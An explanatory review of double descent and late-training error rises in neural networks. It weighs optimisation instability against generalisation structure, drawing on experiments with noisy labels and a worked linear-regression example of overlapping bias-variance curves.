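# Double descent and late-training error spikes in neural networks: optimisation instability or generalisation structure?

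## What is double descent, and which rises in error need explaining?

Double descent is a pattern in which a model's error on new data falls, rises, then falls again as the model gets larger or trains for longer. Classical statistics predicts the first fall and the rise, but the second fall surprised many people who train neural networks. When the whole pattern occurs within a single training run, rising error is hard to interpret. The training algorithm may have become unstable, or the network may be getting worse temporarily on the way to a better solution, and the error plot looks much the same at first in both cases. A sudden jump or a slow collapse late in training also appears as rising error, and these need not share a cause with double descent.

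### Error, loss and how they come apart

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To build one that recognises handwritten digits, an engineer collects labelled images and divides them into a training set, a validation set and a test set. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to fit the training set. The engineer keeps the validation set out of the fitting and uses it to make decisions during training, such as when to stop. The test set is kept out of both the fitting and those decisions, and is used for the final measurement. Training, validation and test error are the network's error on each of these sets. Validation and test error both estimate performance on unseen data, so their curves usually look alike, and most papers on double descent plot only test error.

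But "error" can mean either classification error or cross-entropy loss. Classification error is the fraction of examples that the network gets wrong. Cross-entropy loss for each example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. In a two-class problem, p = 0.51 and p = 0.99 are both correct classifications, but the loss is 0.67 for the first and 0.01 for the second. A mistake with p = 0.4 has a loss of 0.92, and one with p = 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, so a single very confident mistake can add more to the total loss than many correct answers.

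Training algorithms usually minimise cross-entropy, because a raw count of mistakes has no slope to follow. Cross-entropy can keep falling after the network gets every training example right, because it reaches zero only when every correct answer has probability exactly 1. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) points out that this would take infinitely large weights. So the weights keep growing and the network becomes increasingly confident, including on unseen examples that it gets wrong.

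Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that test loss and test classification error can move in opposite directions. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. While its test loss was getting worse, its classification error improved from 29% to 27%. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains this by splitting the loss into two terms. Calibration error measures how far the network's stated confidence is from how often it is right. Refinement error is what remains after the best possible correction of those probabilities, and it reflects how well the network tells the classes apart. In the paper's ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the two terms reached their minima at different epochs. A rise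 in validation loss can therefore come from overconfidence alone, which a simple rescaling of the probabilities can largely repair without changing any predicted label.

### How training moves the weights

Gradient descent computes the gradient of the training loss L, the direction of steepest increase, and takes a step the other way:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but makes the gradient noisier. One pass through the training set is an epoch. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) used batches of 128. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch took about 391 steps and 4,000 epochs took about 1.6 million.

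Adam, the other common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of recent squared gradients (v). Apart from a correction at the start of the run, it moves each weight by η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. By default, v averages over roughly the last thousand steps. A weight whose gradients have long been small has a small v, so dividing by √v makes its steps large relative to its gradient. This helps slow-moving weights, but it can make a step far too large if a large gradient suddenly appears.

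### Overfitting, noise and the interpolation threshold

A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Statisticians describe this with bias and variance. If the same kind of model were fitted to many training sets from the same source, bias would be the error of the average prediction, and variance would be how much the individual predictions scatter around that average. A small model is too rigid and has high bias. A larger one can follow the data more closely, but it also fits the chance patterns, so its variance goes up. Test error combines the two, so it falls and then rises in a U shape as the model grows. Stuart Geman and two colleagues argued in 1992 that neural networks obey this trade-off as they get wider. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) contrasts their claim with growing evidence that wider networks generalise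 better.

Label noise gives a model more accidental patterns to fit. The term covers both wrong labels and inherently uncertain ones, and experimenters often add noise on purpose. Nakkiran's group swapped each label, with a set probability, for a random incorrect one. They did this once, before training, so a frog mislabelled as a truck kept that label in every epoch and the network could memorise it.

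The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model and its training procedure can only just fit every training example, including any with wrong labels. For simple linear models, it falls where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. For deep networks, the number of weights is a poor guide because a network that could fit the data may not have trained for long enough to do so. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined effective model complexity as the largest number of samples on which a training procedure reaches near-zero training error on average. It depends on the network, the data and the training time. They had no principled way to choose the cut-off for "near-zero" and used 0.1.

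### Double descent before and after it had a name

Model-wise double descent appears when an experimenter trains a series of models of increasing size, each to completion, and plots test error against size. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*. In one demonstration, they used 10,000 handwritten digits to train a model that amounts to a two-layer network with a frozen random first layer. As they added features, test error followed the familiar U, falling and then rising to a peak at exactly 10,000 features, where the model was no better than guessing. With more features, error fell again, to below the bottom of the U.

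Their explanation depends on how many perfect fits exist. At the threshold there is essentially one way to fit all the data, and it needs huge coefficients because features that barely occur in the data have to account for whatever the other features leave unexplained. Past the threshold there are many perfect fits. The fitting procedure finds the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smoother, and a bigger model makes smoother fits available.

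Physicists had seen the peak thirty years earlier. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and colleagues, who fitted linear classifiers to artificial data and varied the number of examples instead of the number of parameters. In 1990, Opper and colleagues proved that, in particular settings, error improves as soon as the ratio of examples to parameters moves away from 1 in either direction. In 1992, Anders Krogh and John Hertz solved the training dynamics of a linear perceptron and found that noisy examples raise error most near that ratio. Duin plotted curves much like Belkin's on real data in 2000. Loog's letter also mentions that the support vector machine, a linear method, shows no peak, so the peak depends on the choice of loss as well as the threshold.

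Belkin and colleagues argue that few people noticed double descent because ordinary good practice hides it. The peak is narrow, so a coarse sweep of model sizes can miss it. Regularisation, meaning any device that discourages complicated fits, flattens it. Practitioners also usually stop training once validation error stops improving, before the network fits all the training data. The pattern is not peculiar to neural networks, since Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces it with a linear model.

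In epoch-wise double descent, the network stays the same size and its test error falls, rises and falls again during a single training run. Nakkiran and colleagues reported this in deep networks in 2019. They proposed that longer training raises effective model complexity, so a large network crosses the interpolation threshold partway through, but this remains a contested hypothesis. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) still calls the epoch-wise form the "less explored variant".

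### Three different rises

The mid-training rise is the middle part of an epoch-wise curve. Test error drops quickly to a first minimum, climbs to a peak, then falls again in the second descent, sometimes below the first minimum. Training error keeps falling throughout. The full curve can take hundreds or thousands of epochs. *Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that, with noisy labels, test error climbs while the network memorises the wrongly labelled examples, whereas most of the examples it memorises later have clean labels.

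While it is happening, this rise looks like ordinary overfitting, and only a later fall in test error distinguishes the two. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example from image-generating networks, though it distinguishes their curves from the usual ones in supervised learning. In the larger networks, test loss reached a first minimum after about 10,000 updates, rose, and fell again much later. In the mid-sized networks, it rose and had not fallen again by the end of training.

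A late rise in test error begins when the network already generalises well, perhaps after a second descent, and the network then gets worse and stays worse. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found one by training a small digit classifier for far longer than usual. Their network showed grokking, in which good test performance arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. Test accuracy started to climb steeply after about 100,000 steps and peaked near 1 million. By about 10 million steps it had dropped to roughly one half, while training accuracy was still perfect. The collapse took up about nine-tenths of the run, though it looks short on the logarithmic axis used in such plots.

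Spikes are much faster, with the loss shooting up and coming back within a small part of the run, often within a few steps. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on training large language models, separates narrow spikes that recover on their own from wide ones that need intervention. It reports that Google's engineers saw roughly 20 spikes while training the 540-billion-parameter language model PaLM. They handled them by returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batch that had set off the spike. A wide spike that never recovers on its own is hard to classify, because only its duration separates it from a lasting rise.

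The timing of a rise in error does not settle which event it is, either. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied spikes that recur late in training, after the network has reached perfect training accuracy. These are spikes rather than late rises because the loss comes back down. It also matters which curve is plotted, since in one of their tasks, modular division, each spike in training loss came with a step up in test accuracy.

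### Two readings of a rise

On the instability reading, error rises because the update rule moves the weights off a good path. The simplest case is a single weight θ with loss ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by (1 − ηλ). θ shrinks towards the minimum if ηλ is below 2, but if ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.1 and λ = 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and after ten steps the weight is about 58 times as far from the minimum as when it started.

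In a real network, the role of λ is played by sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the training loss. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) attributes runaway growth in the weights, which then shows up as spikes, mainly to sharpness above 2/η. Exceeding this threshold does not always lead to runaway growth, since networks can train for long periods with sharpness hovering around 2/η, a regime researchers call the edge of stability. Adam rescales each weight's step, so its stability depends on the curvature after rescaling.

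On the structural reading, the optimiser reduces the training loss smoothly, with no runaway step, but passes through worse predictors on the way down. Under gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, the training loss changes at the rate −‖∇L_train‖², which can never be positive. The test loss changes at the rate −∇L_test · ∇L_train, which is positive whenever the two gradients point in conflicting directions. Such a conflict could plausibly arise while a network is memorising wrong labels. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) describes one way to get the whole double-descent shape without instability. Different parts of a model learn at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve, and two such curves with minima at different times can add up to a curve with two dips.

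A rise in error can disappear under new optimiser settings even when instability did not cause it. Heckel and Yilmaz removed epoch-wise double descent from two image classifiers by giving different layers different step sizes, and they attribute this to aligning the layers' learning. A more telling test is to shrink every step by the same factor and train for proportionally longer. An instability that depends on crossing 2/η should disappear once the steps are small enough, whereas a structural rise should still appear after proportionally more steps, at least under plain gradient descent. With SGD, smaller steps also reduce the noise from random batches, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

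Optimisation instability and generalisation structure can each explain different rises, even within one run, as when a spike occurs during a slow mid-training rise. Instability is the obvious candidate for a spike, and structure for the mid-training rise. The late rise is harder to attribute. Training accuracy stays perfect throughout, which gives no sign of instability, but the weights can change a lot before any training example is misclassified.

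## When does test error rise and then fall again during training?

Epoch-wise double descent is clearest when a large network trains for much longer than usual on data with some wrong labels, with little to stop it memorising them. Nakkiran and colleagues used this setup in 2019, and several later studies repeat it with small changes. Much of what researchers know about the mid-training rise in test error therefore comes from one kind of experiment, on small photographs with artificial labelling mistakes.

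### The 2019 experiments

The main network was ResNet18. Its four blocks of layers contain k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image), and the standard version has k = 64. Nakkiran's group varied k to get networks with the same design but very different sizes. They corrupted 10 to 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, randomly cropped and flipped the images, and trained with Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0001 for 4,000 epochs. They did not use weight decay (a steady pull on the weights towards zero) or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), both of which would have discouraged memorising. They also trained a plainer five-layer convolutional network with SGD, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and shrinking it with the inverse square root of the number of steps.

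With 20% of the labels wrong, the way test error changed during training depended on the size of the ResNet. The smallest networks never came close to fitting the training set, and their test error fell throughout the run. Medium-sized networks only just reached near-zero training error by the end. Their test error fell and then rose, so the textbook advice to stop early was right for them. In the large networks, test error rose as training error approached zero, peaked, and then fell again. In some runs with 10% of the labels wrong, test error ended below its first minimum, so stopping when it first rose would have produced a worse network.

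Nakkiran and colleagues did not find epoch-wise double descent in any of the clean-label settings they checked, but they think label noise is a proxy for something more general, a mismatch between the data and what the model can easily express. In their thought experiment, the wrong labels come from a hidden rule that is too complicated for the network to detect. The labels then contain no real noise, because an ideal classifier could learn the rule, but the network would behave exactly as it did with random mistakes.

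Nakkiran's group then kept ResNet18, CIFAR-10 and 20% noise but varied the optimiser, comparing Adam, plain SGD, and SGD with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step (here 0.9) to the next. They ran each optimiser from several starting learning rates, with the rate held constant, lowered on the inverse-square-root schedule, or cut whenever training loss stopped improving. Double descent appeared reliably across these settings, and its peak moved with the point at which the network fitted its training data.

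This counts against an instability specific to one update rule. Adam and plain SGD become unstable under different conditions, so there is no obvious reason for both to do so just as training error nears zero. An instability common to all the optimisers remains possible, because Nakkiran and colleagues neither tracked sharpness nor tested whether the rise persists with ever smaller steps and proportionally longer runs. They did encounter instability in a separate experiment on weight decay, where one starting learning rate did not suit every setting. This added some noise to the overall pattern in their plot of test error.

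### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran's explanation for the moving peak uses effective model complexity, which has a formal definition. A training procedure T takes a set S of n labelled examples from a source D and returns a classifier T(S). Then

EMC(T) = max { n : E[Error_S(T(S))] ≤ ε }

where Error_S is the error on the training set itself, E averages over random draws of S, and ε is a small cut-off. Training time is part of T. Suppose that 100 epochs are enough for a network to fit 10,000 examples and no more, while 1,000 epochs are enough for 80,000. On a training set of 50,000, this network crosses the interpolation threshold somewhere between those two times, although its size never changes. Wrong labels are harder to fit, so adding them lowers the EMC and delays the crossing.

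The generalised double-descent hypothesis compares EMC with n:

- If EMC is sufficiently smaller than n, any change to the procedure that raises EMC lowers test error.
- If EMC is sufficiently larger than n, any such change also lowers test error.
- If EMC is close to n, such a change might lower test error or raise it.

Training for longer is one such change, so a large network passes through all three cases in a single run.

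Nakkiran and colleagues call the hypothesis informal. They chose ε arbitrarily and did not define "sufficiently" smaller or larger. They also could not predict the width of the critical interval around the threshold, which depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they did not fully understand. These gaps make the hypothesis hard to refute. Inside the interval, it allows test error to rise or fall, so even a flat curve there would be compatible with it.

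EMC also leaves the cause open, because it depends only on how many examples a training procedure ends up fitting. A run with large, unstable steps could have the same EMC as a run with tiny ones. Belkin's explanation of the model-wise peak, that there are few perfect fits at the threshold, doesn't carry over easily either. A large ResNet has many perfect fits available from the start, so a shortage cannot explain why its test error rises in the middle of a run, unless short training puts most of those fits out of reach.

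Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, reran the CIFAR-10 recipe to find out where in the network the extra test error arises. At checkpoints throughout the run, they froze every layer except the last, which converts features into class scores, and trained a new linear classifier on the frozen features. The new classifier predicted the true labels more accurately than the network's own last layer, on both training and test images. So at least some of the extra error arose because the last layer made poor use of the features.

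The features also got worse. While test accuracy was falling, the fresh classifier stopped improving, and the classes became harder to separate in random low-dimensional projections of the features. During the recovery, the features lined up better with the noisy labels than with the true ones, which Chou and colleagues interpret as wrong labels dominating the updates to the last layer. The timing is odd because test accuracy was improving by then. When they removed the label noise, double descent and all of these signs disappeared. This links the signs to the noise but doesn't establish whether any of them causes test error to rise. Chou's group considers the whole recipe non-standard and warns against generalising from it.

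### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

The simplest structural explanation for the rise in test error is that networks learn the correct labels before they memorise the wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, observed this in a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits with various fractions of the labels wrong. After a few epochs, the network assigned most of the mislabelled digits to their true class. Test accuracy peaked at about the same time, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels.

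They also measured how much the network's outputs depended on the wrong labels, beyond what the true class alone would predict. This dependence grew steadily for training images but stayed near zero for test images with freshly drawn wrong labels. So the network was memorising individual mistakes, which doesn't help it classify other images. In their main experiments, no network trained with noisy labels reached 99.9% training accuracy within the 200 epochs, so these runs provide evidence about the rise in test error but not about the second descent.

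Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, followed training much further. They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, using Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001. They trained the deepest, MLP7, which has six hidden layers, for 100,000 epochs. MLP5, with four hidden layers, and MLP3, with two, learned more slowly, so they trained those for a million epochs.

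Only MLP7 showed double descent. For the first 100 epochs, its loss fell on the correctly labelled images but not on the mislabelled ones. From then until about epoch 7,000, it learned the wrong labels, and test loss rose. Then test loss began to fall, although the network had already fitted the wrong labels well and went on fitting them slightly better. Researchers use the term benign overfitting for this state, in which a model fits its noisy training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data.

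With batches of 512, those 6,900 epochs amount to about 675,000 steps, at a learning rate ten times smaller than Nakkiran's. A simple runaway instability would have diverged long before then. But a rise this slow would be compatible with hundreds of thousands of steps at the edge of stability, and Kubo's group did not measure sharpness either.

Kubo and colleagues use test loss to determine when these phases begin and end. Test loss can rise through overconfidence alone, so the turning points for classification error may lie elsewhere. Their networks also match Nakkiran's three regimes less closely than they suggest. They assign MLP5 to the medium regime and MLP3 to the small one, but test loss levelled off in MLP5 without rising, while in MLP3, the smallest network, it fell and then rose. All three networks fitted the training data about equally well by the end, so fitting the noise is not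 enough to produce a second descent, even over a million epochs. Depth may not explain the difference either, because MLP7 was also the largest network. Judging by the layer sizes, it has about 14 million weights, compared with 9 million for MLP5 and under 4 million for MLP3.

### What changes inside the network

A network that has learned to recognise frogs must somehow answer "frog" for one frog photograph and "truck" for another if it is to fit both labels. Kubo's group wanted to know where the two kinds of frog part ways. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 frogs in its training set, of which about 3,500 kept their label and 1,500 got a wrong one. For each layer, they averaged the neurons' outputs (their activations) over the correctly labelled frogs to get a vector a_clean, and over the mislabelled frogs to get a_noisy. They then computed the cosine similarity

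CS = (a_clean · a_noisy) / (‖a_clean‖ ‖a_noisy‖)

and averaged it over the ten classes. A value of 1 means that the two average patterns point in the same direction. The neurons in these networks never output negative numbers, so the lowest possible value is 0, when no neuron is active in both patterns.

Similarity fell during training in all three networks, most in the layers closest to the output. In MLP7 and MLP5, the separation began around epoch 1,000, as the loss on the wrong labels started to drop steeply. In MLP3, it began around epoch 30,000 and remained weaker. Kubo and colleagues suggest that the network needs separate internal routes to give different answers for similar pictures.

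Some separation near the output is almost inevitable, though, because the last hidden layer has to differ between two frogs for the network to give them different labels. The mislabelled frogs also carry nine different wrong labels, so their average activation mixes nine patterns, which could lower the similarity even if the network has no special route for noise. Correctly classified test images produced activations much like those of correctly labelled training images, while misclassified ones resembled the mislabelled training images. This is also largely to be expected, because the test images were sorted by whether the network classified them correctly.

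Other researchers have found less separation between clean and noisy examples. Gu (2024), in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, compared networks of different sizes, including fully connected ones with a single hidden layer of at most 1,000 neurons. Kubo and colleagues discuss related work by Gu's group in which clean and noisy examples stayed close together in the final layer of such networks. They attribute the disagreement to network size, noting that Gu's group saw more separation in larger convolutional networks and ResNets.

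Kubo found that neuron 1462 in the second hidden layer of MLP7 became far more active than any other neuron in the layer, whichever class of image the network was processing. Kubo divided the neuron's activation by the root mean square of all the others, and counted a ratio above 10 as a "large activation". The ratio began to rise sharply at about the time test loss began its second descent. The neuron's activity varied with what the image showed and hardly at all with the image's label. Other groups have reported similar outliers in large language models, where removing a single weight that produces one badly damages the generated text.

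Based on this, Kubo's group proposes that the large activation compresses the general pattern of each input into a small part of the network, which frees the rest to memorise the wrong labels. Test loss could then improve while the network still fits those labels. But the only evidence for each step is that the timing coincides, and the three networks do not fit the explanation well.

| Network | Test loss | Clean and noisy activations separate | Large activation |
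|---|---|---|---|
| MLP7 | Falls, rises, falls again from about epoch 7,000 | From about epoch 1,000 | Second layer, from about epoch 7,000 |
| MLP5 | Falls, then levels off | From about epoch 1,000, as strongly as in MLP7 | First and second layers, just before epoch 1,000,000 |
| MLP3 | Falls, then rises | From about epoch 30,000, more weakly | First and second layers, just before epoch 1,000,000 |

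MLP5 separated clean from noisy activations as well as MLP7 did, but never had a second descent. Both smaller networks grew large activations without a second descent, although the activations came so late that the runs may have ended too soon to show any effect. Kubo and colleagues also picked the neuron to follow by its size at the final epoch, and a neuron chosen that way will usually look as if it has been growing.

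The group did not intervene on the neuron. The obvious experiment is to save MLP7 at epoch 7,000, continue training with neuron 1462 held at its usual level, and see whether test loss still falls. If it did, the large activation would be a by-product of the recovery. If it didn't, the result would support the scenario, provided that test loss still fell when another neuron in the same layer was held instead.

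### Smoothness around the training images

An older set of measurements deals with how the network behaves in the neighbourhood of each training image. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, asked how much the training loss L changes when the pixels x change slightly and the weights stay fixed. Their main measure is

J = average over training examples of ‖∂L/∂x‖

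so a high J means that a tiny change to a picture can change its loss a lot. They call this sharpness too, but it is a different quantity from the sharpness that decides whether gradient descent is stable, which concerns changes to the weights.

They trained convolutional networks of 64 different widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. To keep other influences out, they used SGD with momentum at a fixed learning rate of 0.001 after a short warm-up, and left out data augmentation, weight decay and batch normalisation (which rescales activations). The interpolation threshold was at base width 15. In wider networks, J and test error both rose and then fell during training. In narrower networks, neither came back down within the 4,000 epochs. They found the same trends in ResNets trained with Adam and data augmentation.

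A network that has only just fitted the wrong labels may have a jagged decision boundary, which further training smooths out, lowering J. But part of the fall in J doesn't require any smoothing. For cross-entropy, ∂L/∂x is (∂z/∂x)ᵀ(p − y), where z is the vector of class scores, p the predicted probabilities, and y the training label written as a vector with a single 1. As the network becomes confident on its training images, p approaches y and J shrinks towards zero, however jagged the scores are. Gamba's group also averaged J along paths through increasingly distorted copies of each image, where the loss need not be close to zero, and still found the peak across model sizes.

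On average along these paths, the large networks smoothly and confidently gave the wrong label to a whole neighbourhood of distorted copies of each mislabelled image. This contradicts a popular picture of benign overfitting, in which a model fits each wrong label with a narrow spike and its predictions nearby don't change. Memorised mistakes therefore still cause errors on nearby images, and Gamba and colleagues attribute the improvement in test error to a better fit around the correctly labelled images.

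Networks can also become smoother without generalising better. When Gamba's group corrupted every training label, J still peaked near the threshold and fell in larger networks, but test performance stayed close to chance. In another experiment, on CIFAR-100, they corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of the 100 classes. Test error showed model-wise double descent only for the untouched classes. Larger networks evidently become smoother whatever the labels are, but this helps only where most of the labels are right. Both experiments varied model size, so it is still untested whether a network can also become smoother without generalising better during a single training run.

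Gamba and colleagues are inconsistent about whether training loss follows double descent. They say it does not when discussing related work, but in their epoch-by-epoch results they include it among the measures that do. This bears directly on instability because very small gradient steps cannot raise training loss. If it really rose in the middle of these runs, the cause would have to be the optimiser's step size, its momentum or the randomness of its batches. The published heatmaps use 72 checkpoints per run, which is too few to distinguish a slow climb from a handful of brief spikes. A log of the full training loss at closely spaced steps would distinguish them, but Gamba's group did not publish one.

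## Can error rise and fall with no instability at all?

Test error can rise and fall without any instability, and the clearest proof comes from linear regression, a model with no hidden layers. Heckel and Yilmaz studied this case, where a formula gives the expected test error after every step of gradient descent. Even with small, stable steps, the error can fall, rise and fall again. This happens because the model learns some features much faster than others, and each feature has its own point at which further training starts to fit noise.

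### The error from a single feature

Linear regression predicts a number y from a weighted sum of features. Suppose the true rule is

y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d + z

The features x_i are independent, each with mean zero and standard deviation s_i (its scale), and z is random noise with variance σ². The model has one weight w_i per feature, all starting at zero. Gradient descent minimises half the mean squared error on n training examples.

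If n is much larger than the number of features d, the features barely interfere with one another, and each weight follows its own update. Leaving out the subscript i, it is

w_new = w + ηs²(θ − w) + ηg

The middle term pulls w towards the true coefficient θ. The last term comes from the noise, with g being the average of feature times noise over the training examples. It would be zero in an infinitely large training set, but in a finite one it has some accidental value, with variance s²σ²/n. The training set doesn't change during the run, so g pushes the weight in the same direction at every step. After t steps,

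w − θ = −θ(1 − ηs²)^t + (g/s²)(1 − (1 − ηs²)^t)

An error of w − θ in the weight adds s²(w − θ)² to the squared error on new data. Averaging over the possible values of g removes the cross term, so the expected contribution of feature i is

U_i(t) = s_i²θ_i²(1 − ηs_i²)^(2t) + v(1 − (1 − ηs_i²)^t)²

where v = σ²/n. The expected test error is the sum of these contributions plus σ², which no model can avoid. The sum without σ² is the excess risk. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that, with high probability, the real test error stays close to this formula when there are many more examples than features.

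The first term of U_i is bias, the part of the true rule that the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks with training. The second is variance, the noise that the weight has fitted, and it grows. Their sum is U-shaped, which is easier to see with A for s²θ² (the feature's signal) and q for (1 − ηs²)^t, which falls from 1 towards 0 during training. Then U_i = Aq² + v(1 − q)², a parabola in q. Its lowest point is at q = v/(A + v), which is between 0 and 1 if there is any signal and any noise. So U_i starts at A, falls to Av/(A + v), and then rises towards v.

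The minimum comes at step

t = ln(v/(A + v)) / ln(1 − ηs²)

so for a given signal and noise level, a feature with a smaller scale reaches its minimum later. When one feature is much slower than another, the fast one can pass its minimum and absorb nearly all the noise it ever will while the slow one has hardly started. The total error then rises. Once the fast feature's contribution has levelled off, the slow feature's contribution is still falling, and it brings the total down again.

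### A worked example

Heckel and Yilmaz illustrate this with two features and a step size of η = 0.05. The fast feature has scale 1 and coefficient 1.5, and the slow one has scale 0.15 and coefficient 10. Both therefore have the same signal, A = 2.25. They don't state the noise level, but v = 2 gives a clear double descent:

| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Excess risk | Variance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
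| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 | 0.63 |
| 76 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 | 1.93 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 | 2.56 |
| 2,000 | 2.00 | 1.63 | 3.63 | 3.60 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Error reaches its first minimum at step 16, peaks at step 76 and reaches its second minimum at step 670. Variance grows and bias shrinks throughout. As error rises to its peak, variance grows by 1.31 while bias falls by only 0.71. From the peak to the second minimum, variance grows by 0.63 and bias falls by 1.40.

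None of this involves instability. Gradient descent would diverge on the fast feature only if ηs² exceeded 2, and here it is 0.05. Each step multiplies the fast weight's distance from its final value by 0.95 and the slow weight's by 0.998875, so neither weight overshoots, and the training loss falls at every step.

The example also passes the test of shrinking every step and training for proportionally longer. With η = 0.005, the excess risk is 3.23 near step 162, rises to 3.82 near step 775 and falls to 3.06 near step 6,700. The curve takes ten times as many steps, but its heights hardly change.

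The excess risk rises again after step 670, as the slow feature passes its minimum error and starts to fit noise. It climbs towards 4.0 and, at around step 2,760, exceeds its earlier peak. So a lasting rise in error long after the second descent does not prove instability either. In this model, stopping at step 670 is better than stopping at step 16, and both are better than training to the end.

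A difference in speed doesn't guarantee double descent. If the slow feature had scale 0.5 and coefficient 3, its signal would still be 2.25, but the model would learn it only about four times more slowly than the fast one. Total error would have a single minimum near step 23, because the slow feature would do most of its lowering of the error before the fast one had raised it much.

The example is also extremely noisy. Since v is σ²/n, a value of 2 with 100 training examples means a noise variance of 200, against a total signal variance of 4.5. Heckel and Yilmaz checked the formula in a larger simulation with 4,200 examples and 700 features, of which 600 had scale 1 and coefficient 1, and 100 had scale 0.1 and coefficient 10. Averaged over 100 runs, the true error was slightly higher than the formula predicted but followed the same course, and the match improved with 7,000 examples. Even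 so, the formula predicts a sizeable rise only when v is comparable to a feature's signal, which means very noisy labels whenever examples far outnumber features.

### Step sizes that line up the minima

If the rise comes from minima at different times, giving each feature its own step size should remove it. To put every minimum at a chosen step T, Heckel and Yilmaz derive the rule

η_i = (1/s_i²) · (1 − (v/(s_i²θ_i² + v))^(1/T))

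For T = 15 in the worked example, this gives a step size of 0.049 for the fast feature and 2.18 for the slow one. The larger step size is safe because the slow feature's curvature is only 0.0225, so each step covers 4.9% of the remaining distance. Both contributions reach 1.06 at step 15, and the excess risk falls to 2.12, much lower than either minimum of the original run. After that, both features overfit together and the error climbs to 4.0, so the error curve is an ordinary U instead of a double descent.

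The improvement comes entirely from timing, because the lowest value of each U_i, Av/(A + v), doesn't depend on the step size. With a shared step size, the U_i of the two features can never reach their lowest values at the same time.

The rule is impractical because it requires the true coefficients that training is supposed to find. Heckel and Yilmaz suggest tuning the step sizes by trial and error instead, and this is the idea behind their layer-wise step sizes in deep networks.

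### Unlearned features can act as noise

The formula gives a rise in error only with label noise, since every U_i falls when v = 0. But Heckel and Yilmaz also simulated a two-layer network on data with no noise, and its test error still showed double descent. Their theorem for two-layer networks doesn't fully explain this, because it gives only an upper bound on the test error. The bound is made of overlapping U-shaped terms, but the error need not have the same shape. The theorem also requires a width that grows with the tenth power of the number of examples, though they say this exponent could be reduced.

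*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation that doesn't need wrong labels. In its model, a "teacher" generates labels from hidden inputs, and a linear "student" learns from a rescaled version of those inputs in which one group of features is strong and the other weak. The student learns the strong group first. Until it learns the weak group, the part of each label that depends on the weak features acts like noise, which the student partly fits using the strong features. This noise shrinks as the student learns the weak features.

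Suppose the two-feature example has no noise, and the two features happen to have a correlation of 0.5 in the training set but are unrelated in new data. The fast weight then initially fits part of the slow feature's effect. It passes its correct value of 1.5 at about step 22, reaches 2.15 by step 71, and returns to 1.5 as the slow weight grows. The excess risk falls from 4.5 to 2.12 at step 24, rises to 2.35 at step 71, and then falls to zero. With only two features, a correlation that strong would arise by chance only in a tiny training set, but a model with many features can accumulate the same effect from many small accidental correlations.

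Pezeshki and colleagues obtain the error curve for the large-scale version of this model, in which the numbers of examples and features both grow while their ratio stays fixed. This covers cases that Heckel and Yilmaz's theorem leaves out, where features are about as numerous as examples. The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and treats stopping after t steps as roughly equivalent to a penalty on large weights of strength 1/(ηt). When the labels have no added noise, it reduces the generalisation error to two quantities:

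error = ½(1 + Q − 2R)

R measures how well the student's weights align with the teacher's, and Q measures the size of the student's weights. Early in training, R grows and the error falls. Then the strong features overfit, and the error rises because Q grows without enough increase in R to offset it. Finally, the weak features start to align, R grows again, and the error falls a second time. If the weak features align too slowly, the run ends before this second descent, and the curve looks like ordinary overfitting.

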